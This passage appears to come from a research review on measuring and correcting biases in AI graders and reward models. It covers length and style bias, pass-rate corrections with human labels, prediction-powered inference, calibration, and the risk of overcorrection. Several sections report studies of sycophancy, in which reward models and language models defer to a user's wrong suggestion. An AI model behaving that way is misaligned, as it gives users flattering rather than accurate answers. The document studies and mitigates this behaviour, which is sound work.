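The result also suggests that much of the bias is in the last layer, as in the image classifiers. HARVE changes only that layer's weights, yet it removes 49% to 70% of the targeted errors. The hidden states must already have contained much of the information needed to tell good answers from flawed ones.

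The comparison with fine-tuning is less conclusive. The fine-tuned models in the table trained on all 157 pairs mixed with 785 ordinary ones and gained 7.3 points on average. Based on the reported settings, each model received about 180 small updates with its scoring weights frozen. Three of the models gained less than four points, which suggests the training was too weak to change them much. Liu, Bo and colleagues tuned the strength of the edit for each model but used one learning rate for all the fine-tuning. HARVE clearly beat this fine-tuning setup, but a stronger one might have done better on the same pairs.

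They also tested what kind of information the directions carry. Removing the whole directions raised accuracy on the targeted flaws by 16.7 points. Removing only the parts unrelated to style raised it by 5.3 points, and removing only a general style direction lowered it by 0.8. A developer who knew only that a model was vulnerable to polished writing would therefore have missed most of the gain.

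### Editing individual neurons

Shinoda and colleagues developed a method that handles five features at once: length, paragraph breaks, words repeated from the question, exclamation marks and bold text. They scored 500 RewardBench examples and found the neurons whose activity rose or fell most consistently with each feature. When the reward model scores a new response, they set each of those neurons to its median activity over the 500 examples.

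The method barely changed which responses the reward models scored higher. On RM-Bench's Hard split, accuracy rose by 1.9 points for GRM and fell by 0.8 for FsfairX. Shinoda and colleagues emphasize that the method avoids the large accuracy losses that calibration causes on the Easy split, but it left most of the style bias in place.

The results were better when the reward models labeled training data for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The length-adjusted win rate rose from 37.5% to 41.9% with GRM and from 37.8% to 39.5% with FsfairX. Responses stayed about as long as before, so the gain probably didn't come from correcting length bias. With FsfairX, calibration reached 43.1%.

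### What the small numbers leave out

The number of examples used to find a bias is only part of the data behind these corrections.

| Method | Data used to find the bias | Other data and resources |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration (Huang and colleagues) | 5,970 to about 300,000 scored responses, no preference labels | A formula that measures the feature |
| SteerRM (Sun and colleagues) | 500 generated pairs, no preference labels | Autoencoders already trained for the same base model |
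| Direction removal (Fein and colleagues) | Mostly 500 questions per dataset | Known correct answers, and a choice of strength for some biases |
| HARVE (Liu, Bo and colleagues) | 21 to 48 fooled pairs, from 157 labeled ones | 79 labeled pairs and RM-Bench's Hard split to set the strength |
| Neuron editing (Shinoda and colleagues) | 500 RewardBench examples | The labels of the same 500, used in 100 trials to set the number of neurons |

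HARVE therefore actually needs at least 236 labeled pairs. All 157 training pairs were necessary because Liu, Bo and colleagues had to test every kind of flaw to learn which ones fooled each model. They also checked each strength against RM-Bench's Hard split, which has almost 4,000 comparisons.

Choosing how strongly to remove a bias direction requires labeled data because the best strength varies between models. Fein and colleagues corrected a preference for responses labeled as highly confident and measured the correlation between the confidence label a reward model preferred and whether the answer was correct. Full removal raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 for the Qwen-based 8B Skywork model but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 for the Llama-based one. At half strength, the Llama model stayed at 0.35. The direction evidently carried useful information as well as bias in the Llama model,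 and a developer could learn this only by comparing the model's preferences with correct answers.

Someone also has to identify the bias first, because every method here starts from a named feature or a set of known mistakes. All but calibration require access to the model's internals, so they can't be used on AI graders that developers can use only through a company's interface. Calibration can still work on those graders. Huang and colleagues applied it to GPT-4's pairwise verdicts by converting its probabilities into score gaps.

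The largest hidden input is the reward model's original training. An edit can stop a bias from outweighing what the model learned about quality, but it can't add what the model never learned. DeBERTa originally scored long correct answers above wrong ones 83.7% of the time. After Fein and colleagues removed the length direction, this fell to 46.6%, slightly worse than guessing.

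## How many human labels does it take to correct an AI grader's verdicts?

The number of labels needed depends on what a developer wants to correct. A few hundred human labels can correct an average, such as the share of responses that an AI grader passes, but they don't change the individual verdicts. Correcting the probability behind each verdict has worked best with thousands of labeled comparisons, and correcting the grader itself requires training it. An accurate average is enough to compare two language models but not to choose training data, because every wrong verdict puts a wrong label into the training set.

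### Correcting a pass rate

Suppose a grader marks each response as a pass or a fail, and human verdicts define which responses are really good. The grader's sensitivity is the share of good responses that it passes, and its specificity is the share of bad responses that it fails. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, correct the pass rate with a 1978 formula for medical screening tests. If θ is the true share of good responses, the grader's pass rate is

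p = sensitivity × θ + (1 − specificity) × (1 − θ)

Solving for θ gives the corrected rate:

θ = (p + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If a grader with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7 passes 62% of 1,000 responses, the corrected pass rate is 0.32 / 0.6, or 53.3%. About 533 of the responses are good, and the grader failed 53 of them. It also passed 140 of the 467 bad ones. The formula gives the number of wrong verdicts but doesn't identify them, so they remain uncorrected.

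This grader overstates the pass rate when fewer than 75% of responses are good and understates it when more are. It also understates the differences between language models. If one model's true pass rate is 10 points higher than another's, the grader's figures will differ by only 6 points.

People have to label some responses to estimate the sensitivity and specificity. If the grader has judged a very large number of responses, nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from those labels:

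variance = [(1 − θ)² × specificity × (1 − specificity) / m₀ + θ² × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity) / m₁] / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)²

Here m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of bad and good responses that people have labeled. With 100 of each, the standard error in the example is 4.5 points, so the 95% confidence interval extends about 9 points either way. With 400 of each, the standard error is 2.2 points. Weaker graders need more labels for the same precision because their denominator is smaller. The denominator nearly triples the variance for this grader, and would multiply it by 11 for a grader with a sensitivity of 0.7 and a specificity of 0.6.

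Lee and colleagues simulated the same grader with 1,000 graded responses and 200 human labels. The corrected 95% intervals contained the true rate about 95% of the time, while intervals around the raw pass rate almost never did. They then estimated the win rates of six older language models on Chatbot Arena, with GPT-4.1-mini as the grader and a tenth of the human votes as labels. The intervals were again reliable, but at 18 to 27 points they were too wide to separate models of similar quality.

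### Deciding which responses to label

Good and bad responses contribute separately to the variance, so it matters how a developer divides the labels between them. Lee and colleagues propose starting with a small pilot, for example ten good and ten bad responses, to get rough estimates of the two error rates. The developer then divides the whole budget so that

m₀ / m₁ ≈ (1/p − 1) × √[(1 − specificity) / (1 − sensitivity)]

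In the example this ratio is 1.06, so an equal split was already close to the best one. If the same grader passed 81% of responses, the corrected rate would be 85%, and the rule would assign 142 of 200 labels to good responses. The standard error would then be 3.9 points, compared with 4.4 for an equal split. An equal split would need about 260 labels to reach 3.9.

But nobody knows whether a response is good until a person has labeled it. When 85% of responses are good, a developer would have to label about 390 randomly chosen responses to find the 58 bad ones needed for that split. The scheme therefore suits developers who already have a stock of labeled good and bad responses.

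### Getting more from the same labels

A developer could also estimate the pass rate from the human labels alone. With 200 random responses, the standard error would be √(0.533 × 0.467 / 200), or 3.5 points, which is lower than the 4.5 points from the corrected grader.

Lee and colleagues calculate that a grader with equal sensitivity and specificity needs more than about 85% on both for the correction to beat human labels alone, even in the most favorable case, where half of the responses are good. None of the seven graders they tested on Chatbot Arena comparisons was accurate enough, although GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on another test, AlpacaEval.

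The correction does poorly here because it uses the labels only to learn how the grader errs, and discards what they reveal about the pass rate itself. Prediction-powered inference (PPI) uses both kinds of information. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, compare several versions, which all combine a small set of human labels with a large set of grader verdicts. The tuned version is

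corrected rate = h + λ × (g_rest − g_labeled)

where h is the share of the labeled responses that people pass, g_labeled is the share of those same responses that the grader passes, and g_rest is the grader's pass rate on the rest. The number λ sets how much the grader counts. At 0 the estimate uses human labels alone, and at 1 it is the original version of PPI, which subtracts the grader's average error from its pass rate.

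For example, people might pass 56.5% of 200 random responses. If the grader passes 65% of the same 200 and 62% of the rest, the labeled sample was probably a little better than average. Original PPI lowers the human figure by the full 3 points, to 53.5%. The best λ for this grader is about 0.63, which lowers the figure by about 1.9 points, to 54.6%.

The next table applies the two papers' variance formulas to the example grader, assuming a very large number of grader verdicts.

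| Method | Standard error with 200 labels | Labels needed for a standard error of 2 points |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity-specificity correction | 4.5 points | 990 |
| Human labels alone | 3.5 points | 620 |
| Original PPI | 3.0 points | 465 |
| Tuned PPI | 2.8 points | 385 |

Chen and colleagues prove that, in large samples, original PPI has lower variance than the sensitivity-specificity correction unless the grader is perfect. They also prove that no standard method can beat tuned PPI on pass-or-fail verdicts without further information.

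The grader's accuracy limits how much even the best method can reduce the number of human labels needed. With unlimited grader verdicts, tuned PPI cuts that number by a fraction ρ², where ρ is the correlation between the grader's verdicts and people's. For the example grader, whose correlation is 0.62, the reduction is 38%. A 50% reduction would require a correlation of 0.71, and a 90% reduction would require 0.95.

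Real graders can fall well short of this. Chen and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 to estimate how often people on Chatbot Arena preferred Claude Opus 4 to each of three other models, with only 41 to 49 human votes per pair as labels. The 90% intervals from tuned PPI were reliable and 27 to 30 points wide, compared with 76 to 96 points for the sensitivity-specificity correction. But a standard interval from those votes alone would be about 24 to 26 points wide, so the graders don't seem to have saved any labels.

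Other researchers have extended PPI to more complicated measurements. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) adapts it to search results, where people label individual documents but each score is for a whole query. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) applies it to model rankings in which earlier votes determine which two models people compare next.

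### When the labels come from different responses

PPI's advantage depends on the labeled responses being a random sample of the ones the developer wants to measure. Suppose a developer reuses labels from an earlier set in which 75% of responses were good. The example grader's wrong passes and wrong fails cancel out on that set, so original PPI would subtract nothing and report 62% for the new set, when the true rate is 53.3%.

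The sensitivity-specificity correction would still give 53.3%, because the grader's error rates on good and bad responses are the same as before and only the proportions of those responses have changed. Lee and colleagues recommend the correction for this reason. Developers often collect human labels once and reuse them on later models with different pass rates.

But a systematic bias can also make this correction inaccurate. If a grader favors long answers and a new model writes longer ones, the grader will pass more of that model's bad answers. Suppose the example grader's specificity falls from 0.7 to 0.6 on the new model. It would then pass 66.7% of the responses, and a correction based on the old specificity would give 61.1% instead of the true 53.3%. Lee and colleagues suggest estimating separate error rates for short and long responses, but this requires labels for each group. The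 number of groups grows quickly if the developer also splits responses by position, topic or the model that wrote them.

### Correcting each verdict's probability

CaLLM, the method in *A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* (2026), corrects a grader within many groups at once. It starts from the grader's stated confidence that the first of two responses is better. When a grader is calibrated, people choose the first response in about 80% of the comparisons where its stated confidence is 80%.

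A grader can be calibrated on average and still be biased. It might predict an 80% chance that people prefer the first response in two equally large sets of comparisons, one in which the first response is longer and one in which it is shorter. If people choose the first response 65% of the time when it is longer and 95% when it is shorter, the overall rate is 80%, but the grader overrates long responses. Multicalibration requires the probabilities to be right within each group, including groups that overlap.

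CaLLM works in four steps.

1. The grader judges each comparison once and states its confidence.
2. A language model turns each response into a list of numbers. CaLLM subtracts one list from the other and compresses the difference to between 4 and 32 numbers.
3. An algorithm called MCGrad searches these numbers and the stated confidence for groups in which the grader is consistently too high or too low. It uses human verdicts to adjust the confidence in each group.
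4. If the adjusted confidence crosses 50%, the verdict changes.

The developer doesn't have to name the groups. The paper proves an upper limit on the bias that remains in a group. This limit is low if the compressed numbers capture either which comparisons belong to the group or where the grader errs. For example, on the PKU dataset the numbers gave no information about which comparisons belonged to the position groups, but the error measured across those groups still fell from 12.3% to 2.8%. The guarantee is weaker for rare groups.

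A second proof concerns accuracy, which can change only when CaLLM reverses a verdict. If it reverses 10% of verdicts and its confidence in the new ones averages 65%, then 65% of the reversals should be right and 35% wrong, so accuracy should rise by about 3 points. Any remaining calibration error reduces the gain.

The researchers tested CaLLM on five datasets with the open model Muse-Glimmer-30B as the grader. They used four fifths of each dataset for calibration and the rest for testing. In the table, "length error" is the largest accumulated gap between confidence and human choices in any length group, as a percentage. The "named" column shows the results when the researchers also told the algorithm which response was longer, which came first, and which came from the grader's own model family.

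| Dataset | Labeled comparisons | Length error before | After | After, named | Accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 570 | 16.2% | 13.5% | 12.3% | 79% → 81% |
| RewardBench | 2,400 | 13.1% | 5.2% | 4.7% | 86% → 93% |
| PPE | 8,200 | 16.1% | 7.5% | 4.0% | 64% → 67% |
| Chatbot Arena | 43,000 | 16.2% | 4.5% | 2.6% | 63% → 68% |
| PKU | 59,000 | 22.5% | 5.6% | 2.8% | 63% → 69% |

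The datasets with more labels mostly show larger reductions, but they also differ in content, and the researchers didn't vary the number of labels within one dataset. The weak result on MT-Bench may be partly due to measurement noise, because each test there had so few comparisons (about 140) that even a perfectly calibrated grader would show an error of roughly 10% by chance.

Naming the biases roughly halved the remaining length error on the three largest datasets. The form of the correction matters as well as the number of labels. With the same labels, Platt scaling, which adjusts all confidences with the same two-number formula, reduced the length error only from 22.5% to 18.6% on PKU.

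Removing bias may account for only part of the gain in accuracy. With thousands of labels and a numerical description of both responses, MCGrad can also learn what people in that dataset tend to prefer, including their own biases.

### Corrections without human labels

Position bias is the easiest to correct, because a developer can show the grader the same two responses in both orders and average the results. If the grader gives response A a 70% chance of being better when A comes first and 40% when A comes second, the average is 55%. The average doesn't depend on the order, so swapping removes position bias completely, but it requires a second call to the grader.

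*A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* still reports a position error of 7.9% on PKU after swapping, down from 12.3%. The remaining error probably reflects general overconfidence, which the paper's measure also counts. Temperature scaling, which makes a grader more or less confident overall regardless of position, lowered the same figure to 5.6%. Swapping helps more when a grader has a strong position bias. For the smaller model Qwen 2.5-7B, it cut the position error on Chatbot Arena from 41% to 10%.

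Swapping the order of the responses doesn't remove a preference for length. AlpacaEval, an automatic test that compares a language model's responses with those of a reference model, added a statistical correction for length in 2024. The correction fits a regression that predicts the grader's preference from the difference in length, then calculates what the grader would have preferred if both responses had been equally long. The length-adjusted win rates in many of the studies above come from this method.

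Suppose a model wins 60% of its comparisons, which is 0.4 on the log-odds scale that the regression uses. If the regression attributes all 0.4 to the model's longer responses, the adjusted win rate is 50%. The regression learns from the grader's own verdicts, so it needs no human labels. But like the post-hoc calibration of reward scores, it treats any preference that rises with length as bias. In the CaLLM tests, the regression reduced the length error on RewardBench from 13.1% to 7.6%, but on PKU only from 22.5% to 21.2%.

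### Training the grader against several biases

Training can change a grader's verdicts themselves. In *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained graders and reward models to resist 12 biases, including length, formatting, confident wording, flattery, position and claims about what most people prefer.

They also built JudgeBiasBench, the test that He and colleagues used to compare targeted and ordinary data. It contains 4,504 pairs of responses with known human preferences. For most biases, a language model rewrote the worse response to add an attractive feature and the better one to remove it. The main score is the share of a grader's originally correct verdicts that become wrong after the change.

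Part of that score is noise, because rewriting also turns some wrong verdicts into right ones. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, lost 384 correct verdicts but gained 291, so its 10.2% score corresponds to a net loss of 93.

Zhou and colleagues first fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B as a grader on GPT-4o's written reasoning for 100 examples of each bias, about 1,200 in all. They then trained it with reinforcement learning, rewarding correct verdicts on a mixture of ordinary pairs and pairs that targeted a bias. The table shows the effect of changing the mixture. RewardBench measures general judging ability.

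| Training | Correct verdicts overturned | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.9% | 68.3 |
| GPT-4o reasoning only | 26.4% | 68.8 |
| Both stages, no targeted pairs | 20.7% | 80.4 |
| Both stages, 20% targeted | 10.8% | 79.7 |
| Both stages, 33% targeted | 15.1% | 75.0 |
| Both stages, 43% targeted | 11.1% | 72.3 |
| Both stages, 50% targeted | 11.9% | 75.2 |

The smallest share of targeted pairs gave the full benefit, and larger shares lowered RewardBench scores by about 4 to 7 points. The unexplained rise to 15.1% suggests that results vary by several points between runs, so the best share could lie anywhere in this range or below it. Zhou and colleagues report these shares but not the total number of pairs, so we can't tell how many examples the correction took.

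Ordinary training accounted for 6 of the 16 points of improvement. The 1,200 reasoning examples had almost no effect by themselves, but this doesn't show that 1,200 examples are too few. If the fine-tuning ran on all eight processors the paper lists, it made only about 19 updates, at a very low learning rate.

Reward models showed a similar pattern. When Zhou and colleagues added one biased response for each ordinary rejected response, the share of overturned verdicts fell from 30.4% to 12.2%. Adding four for each lowered it only to 11.3%.

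In the training pairs, the worse response had the attractive features, so the models may have learned to penalize those features instead of ignoring them. After training with 20% targeted pairs, the Qwen grader was right on 72.1% of the original pairs and 77.4% of the altered ones. A grader that ignored the added features should do about equally well on both. The worse response also has the attractive feature in most of the test, so a grader that penalized confident wording or neat formatting would score well. Detecting that error would require test pairs in which the better response has the feature.

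## Why is sycophancy harder to correct than length, and when does a correction overshoot?

Length should have no effect on whether a reward model prefers a right answer to a wrong one, so a developer correcting length bias can aim to remove that effect entirely, though the correction can still overshoot. Sycophancy is harder to correct because it means giving too much weight to a user's opinion, which is often right and therefore useful evidence. When researchers deleted the direction that encodes agreement with users, reward models lost far more good agreement than bad.

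### When one direction is enough

Fein and colleagues sort biases by what happens when a developer deletes the direction that encodes them. Length, hedging and position are low-complexity biases, which deletion usually weakens. The researchers put sycophancy among the high-complexity biases, which are entangled with signals that the reward model needs.

The other high-complexity bias they found is a preference for the writing styles of particular language models. All five reward models they tested tended to give higher scores to responses that were more probable under Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct than under nine other language models, with correlations of 0.18 to 0.37. Style is hard to separate from content, and its effect varies from prompt to prompt, so they argue that a single global correction can't work.

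Agreement is hard to separate from useful information because a user's suggestion is evidence about the right answer. Suppose a question has four options, and a user suggests the right one 70% of the time and each wrong one 10% of the time. A grader gives option A a 60% chance of being right, B 20%, and C and D 10% each. If the user suggests B, the grader should raise its estimate for B to 64% and side with the user. If the grader had started with 95% on A and 2% on B, its estimate for B should rise only to 12.5%, and siding with the user would be sycophantic.

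In both cases the suggestion should get the same bonus on the Bradley-Terry scale, ln(0.7/0.1), or about 1.9 points. For a user who is right only 40% of the time, the bonus should be 0.7 points. A correction therefore has to shrink an excessive bonus to a size that fits the user's reliability, because removing it entirely is also an error.

### Removing the agreement direction

To measure sycophancy, Fein and colleagues kept only questions on which a reward model already scored the right answer highest. They then added a suggested answer to the user's message. When the suggestion was wrong, the models stopped scoring the right answer highest in 24% to 63% of cases. The 8B Qwen-based Skywork model had the lowest failure rate and DeBERTa had the highest.

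Some of these failures may not come from agreeing with the user. DeBERTa also dropped the right answer 40% of the time when the user suggested that answer, so any added sentence seems to disturb it. This explanation doesn't fit the AllenAI model, which kept the right answer 99.6% of the time when the user suggested it but dropped it 58% of the time when the user suggested a wrong one.

Bharadwaj and colleagues found that reward models chose flattering responses less often than people did. But they measured tone and opinion, while this test measures deference on questions with a known answer.

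Fein and colleagues then computed an agreement direction from responses that accepted or rejected a user's suggestion, and deleted that direction. The table shows the average results over their four datasets, weighted equally. The first two columns cover questions the model got right by itself, and the next two cover questions it got wrong.

| Reward model | Gave in to a wrong suggestion, before | After | Accepted a right suggestion, before | After |
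|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 67.3% | 64.4% | 43.5% | 29.0% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 Qwen 0.6B | 45.6% | 34.8% | 47.3% | 25.6% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 Qwen 8B | 25.8% | 18.3% | 43.6% | 25.7% |
| AllenAI Llama 8B | 51.9% | 50.1% | 81.8% | 28.0% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 Llama 8B | 29.3% | 24.5% | 39.2% | 26.5% |

On average, harmful agreement fell by about 6 percentage points and helpful agreement by 24. After the deletion, all five models accepted correct suggestions 26% to 29% of the time, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options. On mathematics questions, the AllenAI model accepted wrong suggestions more often than before (88.7%, up from 75.6%) and correct ones less often (27.6%, down from 96.3%).

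Fein and colleagues deleted the whole direction in this test. A weaker edit might preserve more of the helpful agreement, as it did when they corrected the Llama models' preference for confident answers. But even full deletion barely reduced harmful agreement, so a weaker edit probably wouldn't fix sycophancy.

A second test suggests why. They trained a classifier to distinguish agreement with a right suggestion from agreement with a wrong one, using the hidden states from which the models compute their scores. Across five models, it scored between 0.49 and 0.77, where 0.5 is chance, while classifiers that distinguished long from short responses scored between 0.84 and 1.00. The two kinds of agreement look much alike in these hidden states, so a correction that removes one tends to remove the other. The classifier scored highest on the least sycophantic model (0.77) and lowest on the most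 sycophantic (0.49), but five models are too few to establish a trend.

Sycophantic and genuine agreement may be easier to separate earlier in the network. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) found that in language models, the directions for the two are almost perpendicular in the middle layers and partly realign in later ones. Nobody has shown the same for reward models, but if it holds there, editing the middle layers might work where editing the final layer fails.

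A correction can also do damage where there was little bias to correct. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) studied a language model that agreed sycophantically 93% of the time on casual prompts but only 5% of the time on neutral ones. Applying a steering direction computed from casual prompts reduced the model's agreement with correct factual claims by 3% on casual prompts and 30% on neutral ones. A developer who tested the correction only on casual prompts would have missed most of the harm.

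### Training against sycophancy

Fine-tuning on synthetic data is an older approach. In 2023, Wei and colleagues at Google turned public language tasks into true or false claims and attached a user's opinion to each, unrelated to whether the claim was true. Fine-tuning on these examples made Flan-PaLM language models less sycophantic on new prompts. The examples work like ties, because the opinion varies while the correct answer stays the same. Wei and colleagues also removed claims that the model couldn't already judge correctly, so it learned to ignore users' opinions when it knew the answer, but not what to do when it was unsure.

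*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) compared how often language models adopted a position endorsed by the user with how often they adopted one endorsed by a source described as reliable. Models that followed users more also followed these sources more, with a correlation of 0.90 among open-weight models. Training a model to resist users may therefore make it less responsive to other sources, including reliable ones. Blank and colleagues' swapped training pairs reduced a language model's rate of abandoning correct answers to 0.6%, but that figure doesn't measure whether the model still accepted valid corrections.

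*Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025) tested directly for stubbornness. The researchers took 1,000 questions that a language model had answered wrongly and added a hesitant suggestion of the right answer. After training with their method, SMART, three models accepted the suggestion 65% to 80% of the time. Llama 2 accepted it 72.1% of the time with SMART and 75.2% with ordinary step-by-step reasoning, but it resisted wrong suggestions much better with SMART. This is evidence that training can reduce sycophancy with a small loss of helpful agreement, at least in language models.

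### Hiding the bias from the reward model

Two methods from late 2025 train a reward model on representations that contain as little information about a bias as possible. Both require the developer to label the bias throughout the training data, not just in a small corrective set.

Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, add a penalty to the usual training loss:

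total loss = preference loss + λ × estimated information about the bias

For each pair, a small classifier receives the difference between the two responses' hidden states and predicts a bias label, such as whether the preferred response is longer. The penalty compares how well the classifier predicts the pair's own label with how well it predicts labels from other pairs in the batch. If the hidden states carry no information about the bias, the classifier predicts both equally well and the penalty is zero. The classifier and the reward model train in alternation, so the classifier adapts as the reward model changes. Unlike a penalty on correlation, this penalty can also detect nonlinear traces of the bias.

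Li and colleagues created sycophancy by inserting "Yes, you are right." into responses in a preference dataset. They then measured accuracy on clean test pairs and on the same pairs with the phrase added to the worse response. The table shows four of their nine settings.

| Share of data altered | Phrase placed in the better response | Standard model, clean → phrase added | Corrected model, clean → phrase added |
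|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 70% of the time | 84.4% → 82.6% | 87.4% → 88.6% |
| 80% | 70% of the time | 86.4% → 79.7% | 87.2% → 86.2% |
| 40% | 30% of the time | 86.0% → 88.9% | 87.4% → 93.9% |
| 80% | 30% of the time | 82.3% → 90.7% | 88.0% → 92.2% |

In the first two rows, the phrase usually appeared in the better response, and the correction removed most of the resulting bias. In the last two rows, the phrase usually appeared in the worse response, and the corrected models still penalized it. In the third row, adding the phrase changed the corrected model's accuracy by 6.5 points, compared with 2.9 for the standard model. A model that ignored the phrase would show no change. Li and colleagues count the higher accuracy as robustness because their test never adds the phrase to the better response.

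They also showed that a small amount of data can create a formatting bias. In 0.7% of the training pairs, or about 500, the two responses had identical text and the bold version won. In 1.4%, the list version won. A standard reward model trained on this mixture preferred bold text 89.0% of the time and lists 92.5%. The correction reduced these figures to 51.2% and 52.0%.

*Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues, 2025) splits the representation instead of penalizing it. Its method, CARD, first trains an autoencoder, a network that compresses text into a short list of numbers and reconstructs the text from them. Training lets some of these numbers depend on the bias label and pushes the rest to be independent of it. The reward model then uses only the independent numbers.

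The first theorem guarantees that this part can contain everything in the text unrelated to the label, if changing the label changes the distribution of the biased part enough. A second theorem covers unlabeled biases. It uses ratings from several people and keeps only the features that all of them rely on. This works if at least one rater is unaffected by each spurious feature. If everyone likes being agreed with, this method can't separate agreement from quality.

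Ng and colleagues tested the labeled version with the same inserted phrase. As the link between the phrase and the right answer weakened, CARD's lowest accuracy was 63%, compared with 47% for an ordinary reward model and 49% for random scores. CARD stayed within five percentage points of a model trained without the phrase, so that model's accuracy can't have been much above 68% on the same test. These models were so poor at identifying right answers that the results provide little evidence about whether CARD would help a capable reward model that can identify the right answer but favors agreement with the user.

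### A stock phrase and real agreement

The inserted phrase is more like formatting than natural sycophancy, because a program can find it in every response and removing it leaves the answer unchanged. In Fein and colleagues' test, the sycophantic response gives the answer the user suggested, without any telltale wording. The same response would be correct if the user were right.

This difference affects the labels that both methods need. If a developer labels every response that agrees with the user, the correction will suppress helpful agreement too, as deleting the agreement direction did. If the developer labels only agreement with false claims, someone has to judge which claims are false, and the developer could train the reward model directly on those judgments.

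Natural sycophancy also has a different source. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) traces it to people who prefer responses that match their premises, so a reward model trained on their preferences scores agreement highly. The paper proposes a correction to the language model. The method limits training to policies that are no more sycophantic than the starting model and selects the one closest to what training would usually produce. The corrected model can still agree with users, but any sycophancy in the starting model remains.

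The results with inserted phrases therefore show that training can remove a spurious marker of agreement, but not that it can teach a reward model when agreement is deserved.

### Reward models that penalize correct long answers

Length bias is easier to correct than sycophancy, but a correction can still reverse it. In Fein and colleagues' mathematics test, padding the correct answer lowered the accuracy of all four newer reward models. The table shows each model's accuracy before the researchers deleted the length direction.

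| Reward model | Accuracy, correct answer short | Accuracy, correct answer long |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% |
| AllenAI Llama 8B | 81.2% | 56.2% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 Qwen 8B | 84.9% | 71.0% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 Qwen 0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 Llama 8B | 75.2% | 67.7% |

Padding the answers left the AllenAI model's accuracy not far above chance. Fein and colleagues attribute the reversal of its length bias to training data curated to discourage verbosity. That is plausible, since training on pairs in which the longer response always loses keeps pushing the model toward shorter responses after the original bias is gone. But they didn't test this by retraining a model without the curation. They also don't describe checking that the padded answers stayed correct, so errors introduced by the rewriting could partly explain the low accuracy.

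The same models penalized length only when mathematics solutions were heavily padded. On natural solutions, the correlations between length and score were close to zero for all four newer models. In Fein and colleagues' best-of-64 test on chat prompts, three of the four gave slightly higher scores to longer responses, with within-prompt correlations of 0.07 to 0.13. Correcting that chat bias by lowering the scores of all long responses would make the mathematics error worse.

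Length can also be a legitimate reason to prefer a response. A request for a country's capital needs one word, while a request for instructions may need several paragraphs. Bu and colleagues argued in 2025 that methods which fully separate length from reward overcorrect, because some questions need a longer answer. They proposed adapting the correction instead of removing every effect of length. This is consistent with Fein and colleagues' standard, which requires only that length never make a wrong answer beat a right one.

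### Setting the penalty too high

Li and colleagues varied the strength of the penalty they used to correct length bias. At λ = 1, the strength they recommend, the correlation between length and reward on RM-Bench was still 0.47, compared with 0.53 for a standard model. Raising λ to 10 had a much larger effect.

| Penalty strength | Easy | Normal | Hard | RM-Bench overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 1 | 88.9 | 73.6 | 47.9 | 69.4 |
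| λ = 10 | 74.9 | 71.3 | 64.4 | 70.2 |

The overall score rose, and the drop in accuracy on Easy is partly intended, as it was with patterning. If we convert the accuracies into score gaps as before, the effect of style falls from 2.2 points to 0.5, so by this measure even the stronger penalty hasn't reversed the bias.

Even so, Li and colleagues call the stronger penalty an overcorrection, because accuracy on RewardBench dropped sharply. RewardBench tends to favor short answers, so removing a preference for length should have raised that score. The stronger penalty had evidently also removed information about quality. A correction can therefore remove useful information before it fully eliminates the bias, and a developer who looked only at the overall RM-Bench score would have chosen the wrong setting.

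*Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) separates two causes of overcorrection: the correction may be too large, or the feature itself may carry real information. A smaller correction will fix the first problem but generally not the second. Sycophancy seems closer to the second case, because agreement can be the right response.

Lamparth and colleagues also trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with a Skywork reward model, subtracting up to 8 points from the reward per 100 tokens. The average response shortened from 204 tokens to 170, as intended, but accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%. Multiple-choice accuracy didn't change, so a multiple-choice test alone would not have revealed the drop. Training without the penalty left trivia accuracy at its starting level, so the penalty caused the drop. The models also became more confident, and Lamparth and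 colleagues therefore classify the result as one bias replacing another.

Penalizing length might also encourage sycophancy. Lamparth and colleagues analyzed 14,375 responses to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Responses that endorsed the person's behavior averaged about 125 characters shorter than the others, after adjusting for the prompt and the language model. In their training experiment, however, the length penalty did not significantly change sycophancy.

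### How to detect overshoot

A test that checks only for the original bias will give a good score to a correction that creates the opposite bias, so each bias needs test cases in both directions.

| Bias | Errors here mean the bias remains | Errors here suggest overcorrection |
|---|---|---|
| Preference for length | A short correct answer against a long wrong one | A long correct answer against a short wrong one |
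| Deference to users | The user suggests a wrong answer to a question the model got right | The user suggests the right answer to a question the model got wrong |
| Preference for a stock phrase | The phrase is in the worse response | The phrase is in the better response |

The developer should run both tests before and after the correction, because errors can have other causes. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* offers a further check for sycophancy. If a corrected model stops following both the user and a reliable source, the correction has overshot.

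When there is no checkable answer, the developer needs a human baseline to tell whether a correction has overshot. If people choose the longer response in a third of counterfactual pairs, a reward model that chooses it in a tenth of them has overshot. Human choices are a worse baseline for correcting sycophancy, because people's preference for agreement is probably one of its causes.

Even a two-sided test can miss an overcorrection, because it uses fixed responses and a language model in training will write new ones. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on a fixed set of responses can reliably distinguish a successful correction from an overcorrection, even if the true quality of every response is known. They construct cases in which the reward model, the correction and the test data are identical, but the correction improves one language model in training and makes another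 worse.

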